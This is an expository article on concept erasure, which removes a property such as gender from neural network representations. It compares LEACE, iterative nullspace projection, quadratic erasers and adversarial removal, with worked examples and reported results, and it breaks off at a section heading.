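# Why removing one property from a representation often needs randomness

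## What it means to remove a property from a representation

Concept erasure removes one property of an input, such as the gender of the person a text describes, from the vectors that a neural network computes for that input, while damaging the other information in those vectors as little as possible. Preserving the other information is the hard part, since it is easy to destroy all of it. Concept erasure began with attempts to remove gender from word vectors, and much of its theory comes from older work on releasing private data.

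A standard test case comes from De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, who collected 397,340 online biographies of people in twenty-eight occupations, from professors (118,400 of them) to rappers (1,406). They inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, cut off the opening sentence that names the occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the remaining text. Such a classifier works on a list of numbers. One way to get that list is to look up a vector for each word and take the average; larger language models compute it through many layers. Either way the resulting vector is a representation, written X. The property to remove, here gender, which the dataset records as binary, is A. (Research papers usually say "concept" where this text says "property".)

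Deleting explicitly gendered words is not enough. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr", and the classifiers still recognised some occupations more reliably for one gender than for the other. The gaps shrank but still correlated with the share of women in each occupation. Across three kinds of representation, with and without the deletions, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.86. The remaining text carries hints of gender into X, so the removal has to act on X itself. An erasure map is a function, or a random procedure, that does this by turning X into a new vector Z. A deterministic map always gives the same Z for the same X, while a randomised map draws Z from a probability distribution that depends on X.

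People erase properties from representations for fairness, for privacy, and to study how models work. *Bias in Bios* suggests the fairness reason, and *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of a company that builds a résumé-screening system and wants gender to have no effect on whom it hires. Privacy matters because hospitals increasingly share vectors computed from medical images in place of the images. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies vectors of chest X-rays that a hospital releases so that others can detect collapsed lungs. The same vectors can reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, and so disclose a past invasive treatment without anyone's agreement. Researchers also use erasure to test whether a model relies on a property, since a vector can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar,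 Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) erased part of speech from a language model's representations, passed the result to the layer that predicts words, and measured how much the predictions changed.

### Two standards of removal

Researchers usually check an erasure with a probe, a classifier trained to predict a property from a representation. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) describes the common practice of training one probe on Z for the erased property and others for properties that should survive. On the biographies, a good result is a gender probe that does no better than guessing and a profession probe that does about as well as before. Leakage is the information Z still carries about A, and utility is the information it keeps about the rest of X.

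A probe may fail to recover a property only because the probe is too weak, so any definition of successful removal has to specify which probes must fail. Researchers have settled on two very different standards.

Linear guardedness is the weaker condition. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of Z plus a constant. Z is linearly guarded if no such probe can predict A with a lower average loss than a constant guess. This must hold for every convex loss function, including cross-entropy, which most classifiers are trained with. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that Z is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same average vector, which is easy to arrange and check.

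They are also compatible with total disclosure. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, use an example with four clusters, and it is worth putting numbers on it. Suppose X has two coordinates and the biographies fall into four equally large clusters, women at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), men at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups average to (0, 0), so a linear probe trained in the usual way settles on a constant. Yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. (Even a straight line does something here: one that cuts off the corner at (1, 1) puts three clusters of the four on the correct side. Guardedness limits average loss, not accuracy.)

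The stronger standard, perfect erasure, requires Z and A to be statistically independent, so that no probe of any kind beats guessing. Mutual information puts a number on the distance from that ideal. It is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other:

I(Z;A) = H(A) − H(A|Z)

The entropy H(A) measures the uncertainty about A before Z is known and equals −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), summed over the values of A. H(A|Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. With equal numbers of women and men, H(A) is one bit. If Z always shifts the odds to 75:25 in one direction or the other, H(A|Z) is about 0.81 bits, so the leakage, H(A) − H(A|Z), is only about 0.19 bits, even though the best guesser is now right three times in four. In the four-cluster example, the leakage is the full bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent,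 so erasure is perfect when I(Z;A) = 0.

Small leakage in this sense limits every attacker, whatever the attacker is trying to estimate. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, proved that if an attacker's loss for a wrong belief about A never exceeds L in size, then access to Z lowers the expected loss by at most 2√2 · L · √I(Z;A), with the information in natural units (one unit is about 1.44 bits). This bound is zero at zero leakage, but the square root makes it rise quickly, so at a leakage of 0.01 units the bound still allows a reduction of 0.28 L.

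### The two aims as one problem

Perfect erasure on its own is trivial. A map that sends every biography to the same vector achieves it, and so does one that ignores X and outputs pure noise. Both give I(Z;A) = 0, and both give I(Z;X) = 0 as well: gender is gone along with profession and everything else. So the question is always what else survives, and the two aims belong in a single problem:

maximise I(Z;X) subject to I(Z;A) = 0

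*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) states the problem in this form, and its tests include gender and profession in the biographies. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* allows a small tolerance instead of requiring exactly zero. Makhdoumi and colleagues reverse the problem by fixing a minimum utility and minimizing leakage.

The formulations also differ in which maps they allow, and this matters more than the tolerance. Simai and colleagues maximise over deterministic maps, while Makhdoumi and colleagues maximise over all conditional distributions of Z given X. A deterministic map is a conditional distribution that puts all its probability on a single output for each X, so allowing randomness can never lower the best attainable utility. Whether randomness raises the utility depends on the data. It doesn't in the four-cluster example,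 where keeping the first coordinate and dropping the second makes Z equal to 1 for half the women and half the men. This fixed function achieves perfect erasure and preserves one of the two bits that identify the cluster, which is the most that any map with perfect erasure could preserve here.

If 70 per cent of the women are instead at (1, 1) and 30 per cent at (−1, −1), while the men stay evenly split, a fixed function can give both groups the same distribution only by merging all four clusters. Erasing gender perfectly with a fixed function therefore erases everything. A randomised map can erase gender while its output Z keeps some information about the cluster. One such map outputs 1 for the men at (−1, 1) and 0 for the men at (1, −1). For the women at (1, 1) it outputs 1 with probability 5/7 and otherwise 0, and for the women at (−1, −1) it always outputs 0. Half of each group then receives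 a 1.

I(Z;X) is a crude measure of utility because it counts a bit of information about punctuation the same as a bit about profession, so researchers also report accuracy on particular tasks.

### What later computation can recover

The case for perfect erasure as the standard rests on the data processing inequality. If a quantity Y is computed from Z alone, with or without extra random numbers, then

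I(Y;A) ≤ I(Z;A)

Any output Y computed from Z alone can carry no more information about A than Z does, because once Z is fixed, Y varies only through random numbers unrelated to A. So if Z carries no information about A, neither does the output of any classifier later trained on Z, however large.

Linear guardedness comes with no such guarantee, because the inequality fails when information is defined as only what a limited class of probes can extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages in cipher. The messages contain the enemy's plans in Shannon's sense, but a reader without the key can extract nothing usable from them, and decryption creates usable information by computation alone. The same happens with the four clusters. Ravfogel and colleagues show that a linear classifier with four classes can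 assign one class to each cluster, so that its output reveals A completely. Every score the classifier computes is a weighted sum of guarded coordinates, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, and this step exposes A. They also proved that a classifier with only two classes cannot leak A in this way when the probes belong to a restricted family that reports just two levels of confidence. That proof does not cover a classifier that predicts twenty-eight occupations.

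The inequality also implies that no method can erase gender exactly from Z and still allow profession to be read perfectly from it. If profession could be computed from Z, exact erasure would require it to be independent of gender. In the biographies it is not, since several occupations are heavily male or female. He and colleagues calculate how much a task label alone reveals about gender. If 30 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men are nurses, someone who knows only whether each person is a nurse can rank a random woman above a random man with probability 0.6, counting ties as half.

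He and colleagues conclude that the unconditional standard, under which Z reveals nothing about A, is wrong for shared medical data, and that Z should instead reveal nothing about A beyond what the authorised task already reveals. They prove that the two standards conflict, even in their linear versions, when the property and the task label each have two values. Suppose the task is to distinguish nurses from everyone else, and the share of nurses differs by gender. If women and men have equal average vectors among the nurses and again among the rest, their overall averages can be equal only if nurses and the rest also have equal averages, which removes the linear signal for the task. With three or more professions, some of that signal can survive. Their objection is reasonable where the task label is public anyway. It has less force where the aim is to keep gender out of a decision altogether,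 and most erasure methods pursue the unconditional standard.

The inequality covers only what can be predicted from Z alone. In the evenly split four-cluster example, each coordinate is independent of gender, but the two together determine it. If Z is one coordinate, it is perfectly erased, yet someone who already has the other can recover A in full.

### Maps that also take the label

So far the erasure map has taken only X as input. It could also take A, the label of the person whose vector it edits. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (Wang, Basciftci and Ishwar, 2017) compares the two cases. Adding A never worsens the best attainable trade-off, because the map need not use A, and in many cases it strictly improves the trade-off.

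Rassouli and Gündüz (2017), in *On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation*, give the starkest case. Let A and X be two numbers with a joint normal distribution and a nonzero correlation ρ. No map from X alone, randomised or not, can then erase A perfectly and keep anything at all. The distribution of A for a given output is a blurred copy of the distribution of X for that output, and this kind of blur is reversible, so if the outputs all agree about A they must all agree about X. With A as a second input the problem becomes easy: subtract from X the part that A predicts and release the remainder. At ρ = 0.5 that keeps one bit, and it takes no random numbers. (Gender, with two values, is a kinder case. Where both variables are finite and X has more possible values than A, Rassouli and Gündüz show that a randomised map of X alone can always keep something.)

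Letting the map use the label as well as X causes two problems. The label is often missing when the map has to run, which is why *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* restricts its maps to X. The label can also leak through the map. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a linear eraser that shifts each group by its own constant so that the averages match. This edit is smaller than any that works from X alone, but in preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the shifted vectors often extracted the property better than networks trained on the originals. For example, women and men might both take the values 0, 1 and 2, with an average of 1.2 for women and 0.8 for men. The eraser could shift the women's values down by 0.2 and the men's up by 0.2, so that both averages become 1. But the women's values would then be −0.2, 0.8 and 1.8, and the men's 0.2, 1.2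 and 2.2, so each value would reveal gender with certainty, whereas the original values gave only probabilities. A map from X alone cannot add information about the property in this way, because the data processing inequality gives I(Z;A) ≤ I(X;A).

### Four approaches and where they part

Linear projection, with *LEACE* as its leading example, uses a fixed formula to remove the directions in which the groups' averages differ. Learned nonlinear and adversarial methods train or adjust a map until strong probes fail. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari et al., 2026) takes this approach and aims to protect against nonlinear probes in general. Randomised maps from information theory draw Z so that its distribution is the same for every group. Noise with a local differential privacy guarantee makes any given output nearly as likely from one input as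 from any other, which hides A along with much else. A number, epsilon, sets how close these probabilities must be.

Their proponents disagree about whether randomness is necessary, which depends on whether real representations resemble the evenly split clusters, where a fixed function is enough, or the uneven ones, where it can keep nothing. They also disagree about whether a property that today's nonlinear probes can't find is gone or only harder to find. Finally, they disagree about the effects of fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on new data, which can change the network around the erasure map and perhaps bring the property back.

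## The case for deterministic linear projection

Researchers who favour linear projection think that networks mostly store properties along straight lines. On this view, a representation has a direction for gender and other directions for profession, and later layers extract a property by taking a weighted sum of coordinates. Erasing a property then only requires removing the vectors' components along a few directions. Belrose and colleagues, who developed the LEACE method, cite interpretability research supporting this view to argue that even deep networks may not require fundamentally nonlinear erasure.

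A linear map also has practical attractions. It is a single matrix multiplication, it gives the same output every time, it needs no label when it runs, and its guarantee has a short proof. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, add an argument from architecture. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so if its inputs are linearly guarded, they give it no linear signal about the property. (The four-cluster example limits this argument, since there the step of picking the highest of several linear scores was enough to expose gender.)

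### From a gender direction to repeated projection

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied 300-dimensional word vectors learned from Google News articles. Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a direction, and arithmetic with such directions can complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title.

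To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and computed the difference within each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction, g, accounted for most of the variation. For every word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they subtracted the part of its vector w that lies along g,

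w − (w · g) g

and rescaled the result to length one. Words that have a gender by definition, such as "brother", kept a gender component.

The chosen word pairs defined gender too narrowly. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Gonen and Goldberg that such edits hide the gender information but leave much of it in place. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns the directions from labelled data. It trains a linear classifier to predict the property and projects every vector onto the space where that classifier's scores are all zero. It then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the process until no linear classifier beats guessing.

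Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on the 7,500 most male-associated and the 7,500 most female-associated words in another set of word vectors. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3 per cent after 35 rounds. Learned directions also worked better than chosen ones, since ten rounds of INLP brought the accuracy down to 54.4 per cent, while removing the differences of ten hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7 per cent. A small neural network trained on the final vectors still predicted gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy, which the researchers expected because they had aimed only at linear probes. However, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which is also nonlinear, did no better than guessing on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear probe is weak evidence that another will fail.

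Running INLP with 300 classifiers on representations of the biographies from Google's language model BERT lowered profession accuracy from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent. It also lowered the fairness gap, the difference in how reliably the profession classifier recognises women and men of the same profession, from 0.184 to 0.095 when combined over all professions.

INLP lowered accuracy more when the property was correlated with the task label. In one experiment, the task was to classify tweets as happy or sad, and the property to remove was whether the writer used African American or Standard American English. When half of the happy tweets were in each dialect, INLP lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 per cent. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones were in African American English, it lowered accuracy from 84 to 67 per cent.

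Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. Later work suggests that the large number came from their algorithm, INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that removing the single direction between the two groups' average vectors gives protection against linear classifiers comparable to 35 rounds of INLP. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) adds that the number of rounds depends on the coordinates. In one example, changing the coordinates raises the count from two to eight, although removing two directions is enough in both cases.

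A small example from *LEACE*, adapted here to biographies, shows how INLP can remove more than it needs to. Suppose four points are equally common, with women at (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and men at (1, 0) and (−1, −2). The second coordinate minus the first is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a linear classifier will use that difference. When INLP projects it out, all four points land on the diagonal where the coordinates are equal, the women at 1.5 and −0.5 and the men at 0.5 and −1.5. The women's average is still higher than the men's, so INLP needs another round, which removes the diagonal and leaves nothing. But the first coordinate is unrelated to gender. The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so removing only the vertical direction would have been enough and would have kept the first coordinate.

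### Why equal averages are enough

One projection is enough here because linear guardedness requires only equal group averages. The proof by Belrose and colleagues runs in both directions.

Suppose women and men have the same average vector. A linear probe's average prediction for a group equals its prediction at the group's average vector, so the probe makes the same average prediction, c, for both groups. When the loss is convex, the average loss within a group is at least the loss from predicting c for everyone in it (Jensen's inequality). Replacing every prediction with c therefore never raises the average loss, so no linear probe can beat the best constant prediction.

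For the other direction, take a property with values 0 and 1 and a probe that minimises cross-entropy. Start the probe at the best constant guess, which gives everyone the probability p = P(A = 1). At that point the slope of the average loss with respect to the probe's weights is

E[(p − A) X] = −Cov(X, A)

If the slope were not zero, a small change in the weights would lower the loss, and the constant would not be the best linear guess. So linear guardedness requires zero covariance between X and A. That covariance is a multiple of the difference between the group averages μ₁ and μ₀,

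Cov(X, A) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and it vanishes only when they are equal. The proof extends to properties with more values. The averages of k groups differ in at most k − 1 directions, so a linear eraser never has to remove more than one direction for a two-valued property or 17 for a property with 18 values.

In practice, the averages are estimated from a sample. He and colleagues point out that LEACE equalises them on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on new data. A fully trained linear probe has to fail on the fitting data, so the usual probe test is informative only on new data. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* describes a case where removing one direction is known to be enough for the whole population, but an edit estimated from a sample still leaves a fresh probe substantial access to the property.

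### The LEACE formula

Any linear map that sends the direction μ₁ − μ₀ to zero makes the averages equal. This requirement settles which direction disappears, but it leaves a choice about where the vectors end up. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, chooses the map that moves them the least, measured by the average squared distance between X and Z. The formula is

Z = X − W⁻¹ P W (X − μ)

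where μ is the average of X and W is the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. Multiplying by W "whitens" the data: it stretches and squeezes the cloud of vectors until it has the same variance in every direction and no correlations. P is the perpendicular projection onto the direction W Cov(X, A), which is where the group averages differ after whitening. W⁻¹ undoes the whitening. (If X does not vary at all in some direction, a pseudoinverse takes the place of the inverse.) In words, LEACE whitens the vectors, finds the part that correlates with the property, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it.

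In the four-point example the coordinates have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1, and the steps work out as follows.

| Group | X | Whitened | After projection | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| Men | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| Women | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| Men | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

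Women and men end up at the same two points, so in this example the erasure happens to be perfect. LEACE moves every point by 1. Setting the second coordinate to zero, as a perpendicular projection would, moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the other two in place, for an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. LEACE does better because the coordinates are correlated. The second coordinate is the first plus or minus 1, depending on gender, so the first is a good estimate of what the second would have been without gender, and LEACE replaces the second coordinate with that estimate.

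Whitening makes the optimum easy to find. Once the coordinates are uncorrelated, one can rotate them so that only the first few correlate with A. Each original coordinate is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and the average squared error of an edit is the sum of the squared changes to those weights. The edit has to set the weights on the correlated coordinates to zero. Changing any other weight would only add error, so the best edit leaves the others unchanged. This holds for every original coordinate, so the same map is optimal however one weights the original coordinates in measuring distance.

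A smaller edit does not preserve more information, though. LEACE and the perpendicular projection send the same direction to zero, so the output of each can be computed from the other's, and I(Z;X) is the same for both. In the example, both keep one bit, the sign of the first coordinate. The size of the edit matters when Z goes back into the network that produced X. The later layers were trained on vectors like X, so an edit that moves the vectors far can disrupt those layers for reasons unrelated to gender.

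The formula is also fast. Avitan and colleagues timed several methods of erasing gender in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and LEACE took 3.7 seconds while INLP took 287. The formula also covers some techniques developed separately. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its internal vectors while it runs. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that steering used to delete a concept is the special case of LEACE in which the vectors have mean zero and are already white.

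### What LEACE did to BERT and to larger language models

Belrose and colleagues first erased gender from BERT's representations of the biographies. Linear probes could then predict gender no better than chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, a much smaller loss than INLP's, and the fairness gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

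Then they refitted the profession classifier on the erased vectors. Accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap rose back to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the improvement. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because women and men can have equal averages over all the biographies but unequal averages among the nurses or surgeons, and the fairness gap compares them within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same problem with INLP, and in their biography experiments they trained each round's gender classifier on members of a single, randomly chosen profession.

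The next experiment repeated *Amnesic Probing* on BERT with LEACE in place of INLP. With 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. The two methods also led to different conclusions about the model. INLP did the most damage to BERT's word predictions at layer 6, while LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The LEACE result is more believable because deleting hundreds of dimensions damages much besides part of speech.

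Because the edits were small, Belrose and colleagues could erase part of speech at every layer at once, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser to the first layer, apply it, pass the edited vectors to the next layer, fit the next eraser to the resulting vectors, and repeat this through the remaining layers. They tested this on Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia language models. As controls, they removed random directions and also ran spectral attribute removal (SAL), an older method that deletes the directions in which the averages differ but doesn't adjust for correlations. The table gives the prediction loss for four of their seven models in bits per byte of text, where higher is worse.

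| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The comparison with random directions supports this, but the size of the effect is harder to interpret. SAL and LEACE target the same kind of information, but SAL moves the vectors further, and its losses are up to almost twice as large. So displacement alone can do great damage, and it may cause some of LEACE's loss too. After LEACE, Pythia 12B does worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, and the missing part-of-speech information probably doesn't account for all of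 that.

The correction for correlations can also lengthen vectors, as it did in the example when (1, 0) became (1, 1). At some layers of some models, the lengths grew out of control during scrubbing. Belrose and colleagues solved this by blending LEACE with a perpendicular projection, which never lengthens a vector, and the blend still equalises the averages.

### Groups with the same average

All of this protects against linear probes only. Suppose X is a single number, normally distributed with mean 0 in both groups, but with a standard deviation of 1 among women and 2 among men. The averages agree, the covariance with gender is zero, and LEACE returns X unchanged. Yet large values in either direction are more likely to belong to men. The two bell curves cross where

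|x| = √(8 ln 2 / 3) ≈ 1.36

Someone who guesses "man" whenever |x| exceeds 1.36, and "woman" otherwise, will correctly classify 83 per cent of the women and half of the men, or 66 per cent overall if the groups are equally large. An ordinary neural network needs only two units to compute |x|.

The 85 per cent that a small network recovered after INLP is evidence against one possible defence of linear methods, that real networks may keep little information in this form. So are Avitan and colleagues' 2026 tests, where nonlinear probes after LEACE still beat the majority guess by 18.3 points on average.

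### Matching the spread as well

The obvious repair is to equalise the groups' covariance matrices along with their averages. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) justifies this by extending the LEACE theorem to probes that use products of up to N coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves. If the groups have the same average for every such product, no such probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss. For N = 2, this means equal averages and equal covariance matrices, which rules out probes based on x².

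Applying the same linear map to everyone often can't erase gender without erasing everything else. In the one-dimensional example, multiplying X by any number other than zero leaves the men's standard deviation twice the women's. In higher dimensions, if one group varies more than the other in every direction, only the map that sends everything to zero makes their covariances equal. A nonlinear function can sometimes succeed. X is positive for half of each group, so a fixed function that outputs only the sign of X erases gender perfectly and keeps one bit of information.

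If the map may use the label, matching is easy. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives a formula that carries one group's average and covariance onto the other's. Quirke and Belrose's quadratic version of LEACE, called QLEACE, instead moves every group to a shared target. For a member of group i with average mᵢ, it computes

Z = Tᵢ (X − mᵢ) + m

where m is the overall average and Tᵢ is a matrix that stretches the group's covariance into the shared one. They choose the shared covariance so that the vectors move as little as possible in total. In one dimension the resulting standard deviation is the average of the groups' standard deviations, 1.5 in the example. QLEACE then multiplies the women's values by 1.5 and the men's by 0.75. Both groups become normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5, and gender is gone completely, because a normal distribution has no features beyond its average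 and its covariance.

Other distributions have features beyond their mean and variance. Suppose X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in one group, and is either 1 or −1 with equal probability in the other. The means and variances match, but the groups can still be told apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) therefore trains its map to match the groups' whole distributions.

Two methods do without the label but remove the property only approximately. Quirke and Belrose's ALF-QLEACE (for "approximate label-free") first applies LEACE, then repeatedly deletes the direction in which some group's covariance differs most from the average covariance. Avitan and colleagues use CovMatch, a simpler version for two groups, which subtracts one group's covariance matrix from the other's and deletes the two directions where the difference is largest. They report that deleting more than two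 did not reduce leakage further and began to harm other tasks. Adding CovMatch to LEACE cut the average leakage to nonlinear probes from 18.3 to 9.6 points, although the second figure covers fewer settings because CovMatch more often did too much damage to other information. In the one-dimensional example, either method would have to delete X altogether.

### When quadratic erasure backfires

Quirke and Belrose gave these erasers a harder test than a probe on finished vectors. They erased the class label (A) from the pixels of training images (X), then trained networks from scratch to predict the label. Earlier research suggests that networks learn first from class averages, then from covariances, and only later from subtler patterns. Quirke and Belrose wanted to know whether a network can still learn once the simple signals are gone.

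They used three image collections (CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and photographs of house numbers) and several architectures, from plain feedforward networks to two modern image models, ConvNeXt V2 and Swin V2. They measured difficulty by prequential description length, which is the area under a curve that plots a network's error on held-out images against the number of training images. A higher value means slower learning. Besides the two erasers, they tested a method that adjusts the images directly by gradient descent until the classes' averages and covariances nearly match. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results after they rescaled every pixel to the same mean and variance.

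| Network | Unedited | LEACE | ALF-QLEACE | Gradient method | QLEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 7.14 | 8.49 | 8.94 | 10.02 | 11.41 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 6.83 | 8.71 | 8.68 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 4.92 | 5.37 | 1.67 |
| Swin V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 8.67 | 9.29 | 9.08 |

LEACE slowed learning in every architecture, although for ConvNeXt the rise in this table is within the reported margin of error. Making the networks wider did not help them overcome it. The networks still learned the classes from images whose class averages were identical, as one would expect from a method that leaves everything but the averages in place.

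QLEACE increased the feedforward network's description length far more, from 7.14 to 11.41. With ConvNeXt, the description length instead fell to a third of its original value, even though QLEACE had removed all linear and quadratic class information from the images. Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. ConvNeXt and Swin at first learned more slowly on QLEACE images than on images edited with any other eraser. After about 16 passes through the data, their error dropped suddenly, and both ended with a lower error than on the unedited images. On CIFARNet, backfiring also occurred outside modern architectures, in feedforward networks with two or three layers.

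This happens because QLEACE uses the label to stretch each class differently, just as the linear eraser uses it to shift each group by its own constant. The stretch itself leaves information about the class. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so all the original images fit inside one box. After QLEACE, each class fills its own slanted box, and a flexible enough network can learn which box an image belongs to. Similarly, if the original values in the one-dimensional example are whole numbers, the women's values become multiples of 1.5 and the men's become multiples of 0.75, so a value of 0.75 or 2.25 can only be a man's.

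ALF-QLEACE can't add information in this way, because it treats every image alike. It begins with LEACE and then removes more, yet in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE alone. Quirke and Belrose suspected that deleting the directions of highest variance evens out the data and so makes learning easier. They tested this by rescaling the pixels, but the results were ambiguous. The gradient method slowed learning in every case. It generally had less effect than QLEACE on feedforward networks, which suggests that it leaves some quadratic information behind. It also edits one fixed dataset and doesn't produce a map that can be applied to new images.

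Quirke and Belrose judge the known quadratic methods "unreliable" and recommend LEACE for making a property harder to learn. They conclude that all the quadratic methods backfired, but in their results only QLEACE, which needs the label, did. Their practical warning still holds, because QLEACE removes quadratic information exactly but may add subtler information, and the methods that cannot add information remove quadratic information only in part.

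Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that protecting a property against every nonlinear probe, without destroying the other information in the vector, is computationally intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspect that erasing a property is at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case X could contain the property in encrypted form. Representations of biographies are unlikely to be that difficult, since nobody designed them to hide gender, and researchers who train nonlinear erasers rely on this.

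## The case for learned nonlinear and adversarial removal

Matching the groups' averages still leaves differences in spread, and matching the spreads leaves subtler differences. Researchers who favour learned removal use a neural network as the erasure map so that they don't have to list these differences. They measure what the network's output still reveals about the property and adjust the network until that measure is as low as they can get it. A network can also represent maps that no projection can, such as one that keeps only the sign of X when the two groups differ in spread.

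How well learned removal works depends on how one measures the information about the property that remains. The oldest approach is to train a second network to predict the property and to count the removal as successful if that network fails.

### Training an encoder against an adversary

Adversarial removal involves three networks. An encoder turns the input into Z, a task classifier predicts a task label T (such as profession) from Z, and an adversary predicts the property A from Z. Both predictions have a cross-entropy loss. The adversary tries to minimise its own loss, L_adv, while the encoder and the task classifier minimise

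L_task − λ L_adv

The encoder therefore does well when the task classifier succeeds and the adversary fails, and λ sets how much the second aim counts.

In practice, one backward pass trains the encoder, the task classifier and the adversary. The encoder computes Z for a batch of inputs, and both classifiers make their predictions from it. Backpropagation then computes the gradient of each loss, which shows how the weights and the coordinates of Z would have to change to lower that loss. The adversary uses its gradient to lower its own loss. A gradient reversal layer, which Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ, so the same step that improves the adversary also moves the encoder in a direction that raises the adversary's loss.

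In the ideal case this leads to independence. Suppose that the adversary can compute any function and has finished training against the current encoder. Cross-entropy is lowest when the adversary reports the true probabilities of A given Z, and its average loss is then H(A|Z). For an imperfect adversary, Tripathy, Wang and Ishwar (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Networks*, use an identity that amounts to

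I(Z;A) = H(A) − L_adv + gap

The gap is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the adversary's, which is never negative and is zero only when they agree. It is zero for an ideal adversary, so an encoder that raises L_adv lowers the leakage by the same amount. With enough weight on L_adv, the encoder pushes I(Z;A) towards zero.

*Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy* (Huang, Kairouz and colleagues, 2017) shows that scoring the adversary by cross-entropy makes mutual information the measure of leakage, while scoring it by accuracy protects only against an adversary trying to make the most accurate guess. Suppose 80 per cent of people are men, and Z splits them into two equal halves, one with 60 per cent men and the other with only men. The best guess is "man" in both halves, so Z doesn't improve anyone's accuracy, yet it leaks 0.24 bits of information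 about sex.

Even an ideal adversary can't remove the conflict between the task and the property. Bertran, Martinez and colleagues, in *Learning Representations for Utility and Privacy*, prove that for any map, randomised or not,

I(Z;A) + I(T;X|Z) ≥ I(T;A) − I(T;A|X)

The second term on the left is the information about the task that X has and Z has lost. The last term is zero if X determines the task label. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men are nurses, the right-hand side is then about 0.05 bits. Perfect erasure must therefore lose at least this small part of the 0.72 bits needed to tell who is a nurse. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019) also proves a lower bound on the trade-off between accuracy and hiding, and gives guarantees for adversarial removal in the limit of worst-case adversaries.

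### The recovery experiment of 2018

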